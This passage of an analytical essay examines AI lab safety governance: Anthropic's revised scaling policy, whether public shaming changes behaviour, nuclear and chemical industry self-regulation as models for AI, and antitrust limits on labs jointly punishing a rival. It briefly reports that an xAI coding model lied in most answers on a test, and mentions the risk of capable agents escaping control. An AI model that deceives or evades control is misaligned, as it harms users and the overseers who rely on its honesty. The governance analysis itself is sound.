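Anthropic's new policy still includes some conditional commitments. If Anthropic has a model that could automate the work of large research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will match them or delay until it can. If a rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to do the same, but won't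 necessarily delay.

These promises resemble the ones that worked best in the race game, under which a developer is safe only if its rival agrees to be. The condition about having a lead also makes sense there, because a developer with a large enough lead can be careful and still win even if nobody else is careful. An unsafe developer finishes a 100-round race in 67 rounds, so a careful one with a 34-round head start still finishes first.

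No rival has accepted the deal that the real policy offers. In the game, developers agree to be safe before the race and can see who cheats. Anthropic made its offer alone, judges for itself whether the conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. If two labs each wait for strong evidence of the other's safety, both could wait indefinitely.

Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was conditional too. The 2023 version had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", which Anthropic later widened to cover a rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Many readers had still taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. The important change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker protections, which it will strengthen if rivals do better or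 if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start with strong ones that it could relax if rivals did worse.

They first reacted negatively but came to think that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise that the company wouldn't honor. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still expected the change to reduce trust in Anthropic, and they feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

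Other labs did weaken their pledges, as the Future of Life Institute found that summer. Nobody can show that they were copying Anthropic, but it is reasonable to suspect it, because eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and labs that follow another in raising standards may also follow it in lowering them.

Disapproval of Anthropic's new policy had little visible effect on its business. In the same weeks, new users were signing up for Claude in large numbers because the company had refused the Pentagon's terms. The people who felt betrayed by the policy were mostly specialists, while a much larger audience admired Anthropic for the refusal.

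Critics also said less about companies that had promised less. According to Gallagher, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, arguing that the rule didn't apply to coding. Somebody would have punished xAI in the race game, but in practice few customers knew the rule existed. If the labs with the strongest promises get most of the criticism for breaking them, labs have a reason to promise less.

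The argument about competitors is also weak because every lab can make it. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic to OpenAI, and both to China, so the argument can excuse any lab from being the first to hold back. Williams and Freund conclude instead that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

The market also may not always punish a lab for holding back. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it paused the release in November 2026. One day's price is weak evidence, and pausing a release is a smaller sacrifice than pausing training, but Hermle and Leicht's argument implies that the shares should have fallen.

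### Developers who answer to other audiences

American critics have the least influence over Chinese developers. An engineer at DeepSeek probably has few friends who read the Effective Altruism Forum and doesn't want a job in San Francisco that criticism could put at risk. A low grade from an American nonprofit may even help a Chinese company at home, where it can present the grade as foreign hostility.

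These companies do have to keep regulators satisfied. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of public chatbots to control what their models generate, and many must register with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch. A company that displeases those officials can lose its market. But the rules focus on political content, privacy and social stability, so a lab can comply and still do little to reduce the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon.

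Disapproval has less effect on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wherever those developers are based. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing and so have no subscription to cancel. The developer can't recall the copies, just as Hugging Face couldn't recall the copies of GPT-4chan that people had already downloaded. Many programmers also admire companies for releasing weights, since they can then study and adapt the models without asking permission. They have often praised Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek for releases that safety critics condemn.

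Restraint in the West can still be useful when rivals ignore it. A reckless developer that is far enough behind doesn't threaten a careful leader's position, and it may depend on the leader's published methods to catch up. Some Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. Zhipu AI, based in Beijing, joined the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set that December. Western critics can do little to enforce these commitments, but Chinese scientists and officials could.

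Chinese scientists have enforced a norm they shared with American scientists before. More than a hundred of them publicly condemned He Jiankui's gene-edited babies experiment as soon as the news broke, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But biologists in both countries already agreed that he had crossed a line, and Chinese and American AI researchers have not yet agreed on where theirs is.

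## When shaming backfires

Chinese scientists could condemn He Jiankui without seeming to attack China. Criticism from abroad often does seem like an attack on the target's country, and the target may respond by behaving worse. Shaming can also cast people out so completely that they have no reason to reform. It can lead companies to advertise good deeds unrelated to the complaint, or change the behavior only of those who had done little wrong. Researchers have studied these failures among governments, taxpayers and boycotted companies, and similar failures have occurred in AI.

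### Defiance

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, studies what happens when governments accuse one another of human rights abuses. In Public Seminar, she argues that the result depends on the relationship between the two governments. A government that values an alliance has a reason to listen to its ally, and it can't easily dismiss criticism from a government that risks the alliance by speaking up. A rival's criticism looks like an attempt to do damage, and a government loses little by ignoring it. But criticizing an ally is more awkward and riskier than criticizing a rival, so governments do most of their shaming where it is least likely to help.

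Terman's main example is a 2009 Ugandan bill against homosexuality, which in some versions carried the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a test of their country's independence, and parliament passed it unanimously. *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Aloisi, 2024), a review of Terman's 2023 book of the same name, reports that President Museveni signed it in public although, by Terman's account, he wanted something milder. A court struck the law down on a technicality in 2014, but Uganda passed another in 2023 that allows the death penalty in some cases. The conduct that Western governments condemned got worse, but the bill had plenty of local support and might have passed without their pressure.

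After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the United States criticized Saudi Arabia, its ally, which made a small concession by releasing some political prisoners. Terman thinks that more American pressure would have won more reforms. Iran, by contrast, dismissed as propaganda a Western campaign for Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom a court had sentenced to stoning for adultery. But Iran never stoned her, and it released her in 2014. A government's angry reply therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

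According to a summary by SIWPS, an institute for war and peace studies at Columbia University, its member Jack Snyder argues that shaming by outsiders can provoke defiance because people easily take it as contempt, especially when it condemns local customs. They become angry and afraid for their group, and religious and political leaders can turn those feelings against reformers.

Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, tested how Chinese citizens respond to foreign criticism. Those who read American criticism of women's rights in China became more likely to think that China respected those rights well enough, and less willing to sign a petition for improvements. Criticism from the African Union had no effect. The backlash against American criticism disappeared when readers learned that it was aimed at the government and not the whole country. The experiment's closest measure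 of behavior was willingness to sign the petition.

People in such experiments read whatever the researchers give them, but in ordinary life they can skip it. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) therefore asked Chinese internet users whether they would choose to read a story about American criticism of China's early response to Covid. Less nationalist people were more likely to choose it, and reading it barely changed their views. Among those who would have skipped it, reading it raised support for the government, though not satisfaction with its handling of Covid.

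So the backlash depends on someone showing the criticism to people who didn't seek it out, and governments sometimes do this themselves. Between 1979 and 2011 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reported at least 228 instances of foreign pressure over human rights. It mostly chose criticism from the United States, particularly when relations were tense. If a leader's own public cheers defiance, L in the deterrence condition is negative for that audience, and the leader may gain overall.

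### Stigma with no way back

In 1989 the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of shaming. Reintegrative shaming condemns the act, treats the offender with respect, and ends in some form of forgiveness. Stigmatizing shaming condemns the person, with a label such as "thief", and does not end. Braithwaite predicted that reintegrative shaming would lead people to offend less often, because they could regain their standing, and that stigmatizing shaming would make them outcasts who offend more.

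Researchers had a chance to test this in 1998, when the Australian Taxation Office began pursuing tens of thousands of people who had bought mass-marketed tax avoidance schemes. The office wrote to tell them that they had broken the law and had two weeks to pay bills averaging more than 75,000 Australian dollars. Many had bought the schemes on the advice of accountants and resented the implication that they were tax cheats. Most refused to pay. The office waived the penalties and interest after a parliamentary inquiry criticized its heavy-handed tactics.

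Murphy and Harris (2007), in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, surveyed 652 of these taxpayers before the settlement. Those who felt that the office had treated them with respect were less likely to admit to evading tax since. But people's views of their treatment and the emotions it aroused together explained only 7% of the variation in evasion. They also answered all the questions at once, so some may have resented the office because they were still cheating it. Feeling ashamed had no direct link with evasion, but wanting to put matters right was linked to less of it. A critic may therefore do better to offer someone a way to make amends than to make them feel worse.

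Murphy and Harris also describe two studies that measured conduct directly. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite compared Australian nursing homes' compliance with care standards at two inspections. Compliance improved most where the inspectors believed in combining strong disapproval with respect and forgiveness. It fell where inspectors used stigmatizing methods or tolerated violations. In a randomized trial, Michael Wenzel and the tax office sent reminder letters to 2,052 small-business taxpayers who had missed a filing deadline. Taxpayers were more likely to file after a considerate letter, or one that explained the office's decision, than after the standard letter threatening penalties.

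These critics were officials who could close a case. Nobody speaks for all the critics of AI labs, so nobody can tell a researcher who quits that the matter is settled. Miller would welcome back people who leave and speak out, but others may go on shunning them. Stigma may also drive out careful people more than others, as opponents of shunning lab staff argue.

### Good deeds that don't answer the complaint

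Companies often respond to a boycott by publicizing unrelated good deeds. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 cases between 1990 and 2005 in which activists called for a boycott of a publicly traded company in the United States. McDonnell and King counted the press releases each company issued about good deeds, such as disaster relief or support for schools, in the six months before and after the boycott began. They compared these counts with those of companies of similar size and reputation that were not facing that boycott.

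| Good deeds announced, average per company | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Similar companies | 2.6 | 2.4 |

None of the boycotted companies' press releases mentioned the boycott. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of these press releases by about 12%, but the sums of money in them did not grow significantly. McDonnell and King think the companies wanted to dilute the bad publicity without admitting that the activists had a point.

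The study doesn't show whether companies changed the conduct that people complained about, and a company can do that while also advertising good deeds. King's earlier research found that boycotts with more press coverage won more concessions. Heinz gave way to a boycott of its StarKist tuna by the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, over fishing nets that killed dolphins. The group's director hoped to brand Heinz as a killer of dolphins more than to cut its sales. In 1990 Heinz stopped buying tuna from boats that netted dolphins.

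OpenAI may have done something similar to the companies in the study. In July 2025, while nonprofits and labor groups were objecting to its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, it announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations. The timing doesn't prove a connection, since OpenAI may have planned the fund long before. Nobody has counted the labs' good deeds before and after a scandal.

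### Little effect on the largest debts

Some American states publish the names and addresses of people who owe them tax. Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015), in *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, sent letters about these lists to 34,334 people named on them in Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin, who together owed half a billion dollars. They also wrote to the listed neighbors of some debtors, chosen at random, which made people nearby more likely to know about the debt.

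Among people who owed less than about $2,300, the smallest quarter of debts, the neighbors' letters raised the share who paid within ten weeks by 2.1 percentage points, a fifth of the average payment rate of about 10%. Among people with larger debts, the effect was close to zero. A reminder of the financial penalties raised the payment rate by 0.7 points, whatever the size of the debt.

A debtor who would pay $1,500 to keep the neighbors' good opinion would settle a $1,000 debt to protect it, but not a $50,000 one. Interest grows with the debt, at up to 30% a year in Kentucky, but the value of a good reputation does not. A Vermont tax official told a newspaper that, among people with large debts, "you do tend to get some people who just don't care".

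The experiment probably understates what the lists achieve, because it left out people who paid to avoid being listed. Those who remained had already resisted for an average of 2.7 years in Kentucky. But critics most want to move the people who resist longest. In AI, one such holdout might be xAI, whose safety grade fell even after criticism had led it to publish a missing safety document.

### Treating critics as rivals

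Terman's finding suggests that anyone criticized over AI safety has an easy defense in calling the critic a competitor or a political enemy. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology his company builds. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its smaller rivals. A week later Anthropic's chief executive published a statement stressing how much the company agreed with the administration, though he also defended the company's support for California's safety law.

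The accusation is hard to refute because Anthropic does compete with the companies it warns about. Chow and Levin studied a related defense, whataboutism, in which a government answers criticism by accusing the critic of similar faults. In their survey experiments, whataboutism reduced Americans' approval of their own government's position and their support for punishing the other country. If a lab that has weakened its own safety pledges criticizes another lab, the other lab can easily respond in the same way.

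Critics of the labs have also faced legal pressure. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that had backed California's law, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, whose founder later said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Both groups denied that he was.

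A subpoena is a far greater burden on a nonprofit with a few employees than on the company that sends it, though a company in a lawsuit may legitimately seek evidence from outsiders. The subpoenaed groups went on criticizing OpenAI. Nobody has counted the critics who kept quiet after hearing about these cases, so the evidence for a wider effect is only anecdotal. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that the subpoenas didn't look good and that saying so might put his career at risk.

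### Admired for being disliked

Some AI companies seem to gain from offending people. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews lab researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become a label for timid people who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. According to Sun, founders now win status by being provocative. The startup Mechanize talks of automating all human labor, and another, Cluely, invited customers to "cheat on everything". Sun thinks this steers impressionable young people away from careful work, although technical safety research has suffered less because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have spoken up for it.

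All this evidence comes from one reporter's conversations, and the companies Sun names are startups, not frontier labs. No survey shows that researchers prefer a lab because the public dislikes it, and the movement of engineers to Anthropic suggests the opposite. The closest example among the labs is xAI. When reporters asked about images in which Grok had undressed people, xAI's press address sent an automatic reply accusing the "legacy media" of lying. That may have pleased Musk's admirers, but xAI still had to restrict the tool.

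### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Somebody fired a gun at the house two days later, but Fortune (2026) reports that the authorities tied only the Molotov cocktail to hatred of AI. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), details about the suspect's mental health emerged in court in July, before the case had reached a preliminary hearing.

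The suspect had written that AI would lead to human extinction. He had also posted about 34 messages on the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. PauseAI told OPB (*Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026) that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, but one was ambiguous. According to The Decoder (2026), he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator then warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

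Peaceful critics had to defend themselves within days of the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that PauseAI and the similarly named Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, but still faced questions. Altman was more conciliatory than some of his peers and called the fear of AI justified, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026).

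The case against the critics is weak, because there is no evidence that shaming of lab staff moved the suspect to act. The suspect seems to have acted out of fear of extinction, which the labs' own leaders have also spread. In 2023 Altman signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No one has measured whether the campaign groups lost members or donors, or whether the attack changed how OpenAI handles safety.

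Still, peaceful critics can suffer for what others do in the same cause. In 2002 a foreign campaign to save Amina Lawal, a Nigerian woman sentenced to stoning, spread errors about her case. Aloisi's review describes how local activists faced retaliation and asked the foreign campaigners to stop. The activists had at least some influence over the campaign, whereas PauseAI could only ban a stranger from its forum.

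Sun expects more violence and points to a shooting at the home of a politician who had backed a data center. When factories automated in the twentieth century, unions could bargain over the terms, but most office workers have no union and no other outlet for their anger. This is a plausible explanation for the attacks, but there have been too few to test it.

### Which critics people listen to

Whether shaming backfires depends on who speaks and how. Some survey experiments find that foreign criticism does turn people against their own government's conduct. The studies suggest that shaming works better when the target wants to keep the critics as friends, and when the critics blame particular decision-makers instead of a whole group and make clear what would settle the matter. Psyche's *Personal and political shaming is running hot, yet it doesn’t work* adds that people resist critics who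 seem hypocritical or humiliating, or who share few of their values.

An AI lab is probably more likely to accept criticism from its own staff, former colleagues, and scientists its researchers admire than from executives of competing labs or campaigners who call the whole field evil. Researchers at rival labs did apparently succeed when they criticized xAI over its missing document, but they belonged to the same profession and asked for something specific.

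Criticism can be respectful and still be strong. In the nursing homes, stigmatizing inspectors failed, but so did tolerant ones, which partly supports Miller's impatience with polite criticism. The inspectors who did best disapproved strongly, then let the matter drop once the home had improved.

It is unclear how far the findings about nations apply to companies. Engineers can change employers more easily than nationality, so they may feel less need to defend a company than a country. Staff who hold a lot of shares, or who believe that their lab is the responsible one, may be more defensive. Managers who circulate the harshest attacks on the company could rally staff who would otherwise never have read them, much as the *People's Daily* did with its readers.

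Friendly critics also have the most to lose by speaking out. Terman found that allies are the most persuasive shamers and the most reluctant. The Google DeepMind researcher who preferred to argue internally is an example of this reluctance. Campaigners have no influence with managers to lose, and their own side can applaud harsh criticism even when it changes nothing at the lab.

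## Whether disapproval needs law behind it

A lab may listen to a friendly critic and ignore a hostile campaigner, but neither can inspect the lab or close it. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies tried to give insiders' disapproval more force after disasters had turned the public against them. Each industry set up a scheme in which executives would press one another to behave better. Other industries now study the nuclear scheme as a model, but researchers who measured the chemical scheme's effects found no sign that it reduced pollution.

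### How nuclear utilities grade one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. They had rarely cooperated before, and *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of how the industry changed, says each had behaved like an "island unto itself".

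*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the inspections worked by then. About 20 inspectors visited each site every two years. A third were INPO's own staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review their report. They watched operators handle simulated problems and looked at how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists, which teach managers to tick boxes.

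INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a plant that got a 5 had to shut down. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes a utility executive on the result: "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

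The public never saw the grades. Other utilities sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant, so its managers had a reason to feel embarrassed and a way to recover. Braithwaite recommended a similar mixture of strong disapproval and help.

A bad grade also cost money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their own plants, looked at the grades and charged well-run sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer an equally good substitute, and none had ever tried.

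A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, gave utilities a further reason to watch one another. The commentator Aashish Reddy explains that operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, and that they all had to contribute to the compensation after a major accident at any reactor. A careless utility could therefore cost every other utility money.

INPO probably made reactors safer. By 2011 the industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and its rate of radiation accidents was about a sixth as high. But every utility with a nuclear plant had joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the government also tightened its rules after 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

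### Peach Bottom

INPO earned much of its authority at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters for more than two years.

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, acted on those concerns and ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for reopening it, an INPO panel of industry experts condemned the plan. INPO criticized the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

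Peer disapproval alone had not been enough. It became powerful after the shutdown because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, and the NRC was listening to INPO. The regulator also benefited, since INPO's inspectors knew how a good plant should run. Other utilities could see what a string of bad reports might lead to. INPO has rarely had to go that far again, and by 2000 it had shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant only twice.

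Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, gives the regulator much less credit. He thinks INPO's experienced plant operators find problems that the NRC's staff miss, and he points out that no law or executive order created INPO. He may be right about who finds the problems. But he also says that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance, which American law requires reactors to have, so even in his account the voluntary inspectors depend on a legal duty.

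### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

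Responsible Care had more than 100 required management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but had never done so, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied on thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could identify the laggards and embarrass them in private.

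King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether informal pressure alone worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

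Members were dirtier than average when the program began, and afterward they improved more slowly than companies outside it. The difference in improvement became statistically insignificant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they don't claim that the program made its members worse. They did find that the rest of the industry improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at the same pace. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

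King and Lenox suggest that membership helped companies hide poor performance. A company that joined looked as responsible as the best members, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had changed anything. Some of the dirtiest companies therefore had the most to gain from joining.

The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Khanna and Vidovic worked on both studies, so the two findings are not quite independent.

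Certifiers may have had little left to improve. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond American regulation in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. Or companies may have had no reason to fear a bad audit.

### What the chemical companies lacked

| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO and staff of other utilities | The company itself, then outside certifiers from 2005 |
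| Who pays for one company's disaster | Every operator, by law | Mainly that company, though all lose public trust |
| Cost of a bad result | Dearer insurance and, at worst, closure | Expulsion in theory |
| Regulator | Hears from INPO about the worst plants | Had no role in the program |

Both industries used private embarrassment, so it can't explain why their results differed. The certification studies suggest that inspection alone can't explain the difference either. The nuclear scheme combined inspection with penalties that executives couldn't avoid.

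The oil spill commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes that replaced regulation instead of supplementing it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the program during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it a failure. Electric utilities persuaded the government to accept their own plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The oil spill commission chose these examples to support its case, and nobody has counted the voluntary schemes that succeeded.

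Penalties can come from sources other than a regulator. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective self-regulation programs discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. They also tend to have impartial checks. Campaigners against AI labs could therefore substitute for some of the law if they had real power over the labs and reliable information about them.

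### What frontier AI has so far

The closest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, about which it has published little. It doesn't inspect or grade its members. xAI, which has had some of the worst safety ratings, was not a member.

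Rival labs can examine one another's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models. But both agreed to that exercise, and it covered their models, not how the companies made decisions. Outside evaluators such as METR are similarly limited when a lab decides what they can see. INPO had about 400 staff in 2011, paid them industry salaries and spent $99 million a year, or just under $1 million per reactor. A lab could easily afford that, but an inspectorate would struggle to match the pay of top AI researchers.

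An inspector also has to look for the right dangers. In 2009 BP announced that it had cut injuries and spills by about 75% in ten years. In that decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators found that managers had measured injuries to individual workers and neglected the hazards that could cause an explosion. Similarly, a lab's models could rarely give offensive or inaccurate answers while the lab was careless about whether its most capable agents could escape control.

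Nuclear executives believed that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* describes how the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan ended hopes of an American nuclear revival and led Germany to close its reactors. AI labs have less evidence that one lab's failure would hurt the others. Many ChatGPT users who were angry about OpenAI's Pentagon agreement installed Claude, so the scandal helped a competitor. A catastrophe might change this, but nuclear utilities had the advantage of learning from an accident that killed nobody.

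The law could give labs a financial reason to care about their rivals' safety. Suppose it made each of five labs pay up to $2 billion toward the damage from a disaster at any of them. If one lab's haste raised the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, each of the other four would face up to $40 million more in expected payments (0.02 × $2 billion). Each would then have a reason to investigate and complain, even if the other three did nothing.

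Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes borrowing other parts of the nuclear system. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophic AI event, up to a limit, even if no one could prove carelessness, and would have to carry insurance. Without compulsory insurance, a company can ignore any damage beyond the value of its assets. Trout's rule also covers near misses, events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. But insurers price reactor accidents partly from long records of equipment failures, and they have no comparable record for an AI that escapes control. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that developers document safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Insurers could at least compare those.

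Under the US government's 2026 framework, labs already give it access to their top models before release. This could become something like the NRC's role, with evaluators passing their concerns to officials who can examine the model themselves. But officials, like other outside testers, would learn little from a finished model about how the lab had worked. The government has also intervened case by case, so a lab can't easily predict what will get it into trouble. For example, the government's order to stop using Anthropic's models had nothing to do with careless testing.

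### Why labs can't simply shun a rival

In the race game, a safe developer could punish a reckless one by refusing to collaborate with it. Real labs that agreed to do this together might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can usually refuse on its own to deal with another. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to deny a rival cloud computing until it ran better tests, a court might treat this as an illegal group boycott. The rival could sue for three times its losses.

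Good intentions aren't much of a defense under antitrust law. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that dress manufacturers could not jointly refuse to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even if the copying was wrongful. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A lab that shunned a competitor for endangering the public would probably have both cases cited against it.

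Even talking about a joint slowdown has led to a lawsuit. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, making subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown, wrote that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. An American waiver might not be enough, because nobody in Europe could give the labs an equivalent (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

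Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together. So labs that want to restrain a reckless rival are much safer asking officials to punish it than punishing it themselves. Researchers and campaign groups have more freedom because they don't compete with the labs they criticize.

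Oil & Gas Journal notes that antitrust is less of a concern for regulated utilities than for oil companies. Most nuclear utilities sold power in their own territories at state-set prices, so their executives could discuss one another's plants without raising much suspicion that they were dividing up customers.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that Congress could pass a law modeled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. A 1984 law, for example, limits the damages that companies can owe over research ventures they have registered with the government. Felstead also suggests that regulators could publish guidance on what labs may do together, which Anthropic asked for in 2024. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that year, so labs have less guidance than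 before.

These remedies are better suited to cooperation that doesn't restrict sales, such as sharing accident reports or testing one another's models. Felstead also discusses an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, which would deliberately reduce what the labs produce. Jointly punishing a lab that refused to pause would be even harder to defend. Congress would probably have to authorize such punishment explicitly, and in that case it might as well give the power to a regulator.

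### The case for a nuclear-style body

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026. His essay in The Atlantic describes a company that releases products, looks for problems and then improves its protections. Bot Mutiny quotes his objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow larger as the systems become more capable. He wants labs to adopt the slow planning and layers of backup used in nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

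The US Navy's submarine safety record supports Robinson's point that organizations can learn this kind of care. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE within 54 days, and as of 2011 it had never lost a submarine certified under the program. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another office enforces the rules. A lab could adopt the same division of power now, so that the executive who wants to launch a model no longer decides whether its tests were good enough.

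However, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI will behave safely, whereas naval engineers know how to keep water out of a hull. An AI inspectorate could confirm that a lab had run its tests and that the testers had the power to delay a launch, but not that the tests would catch a dangerous model. Reactors also stay in one place and use few designs, while a lab may release several new models in the two years between INPO-style inspections. And a lab would be reluctant to admit inspectors on loan from a competitor, because its methods are its most valuable secret.

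*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper on the lessons of aviation and nuclear power, is more hopeful about using the companies' expertise without overburdening them. That expertise is a good reason to involve them, but the chemical companies had plenty of it too, so expertise alone does not ensure restraint.

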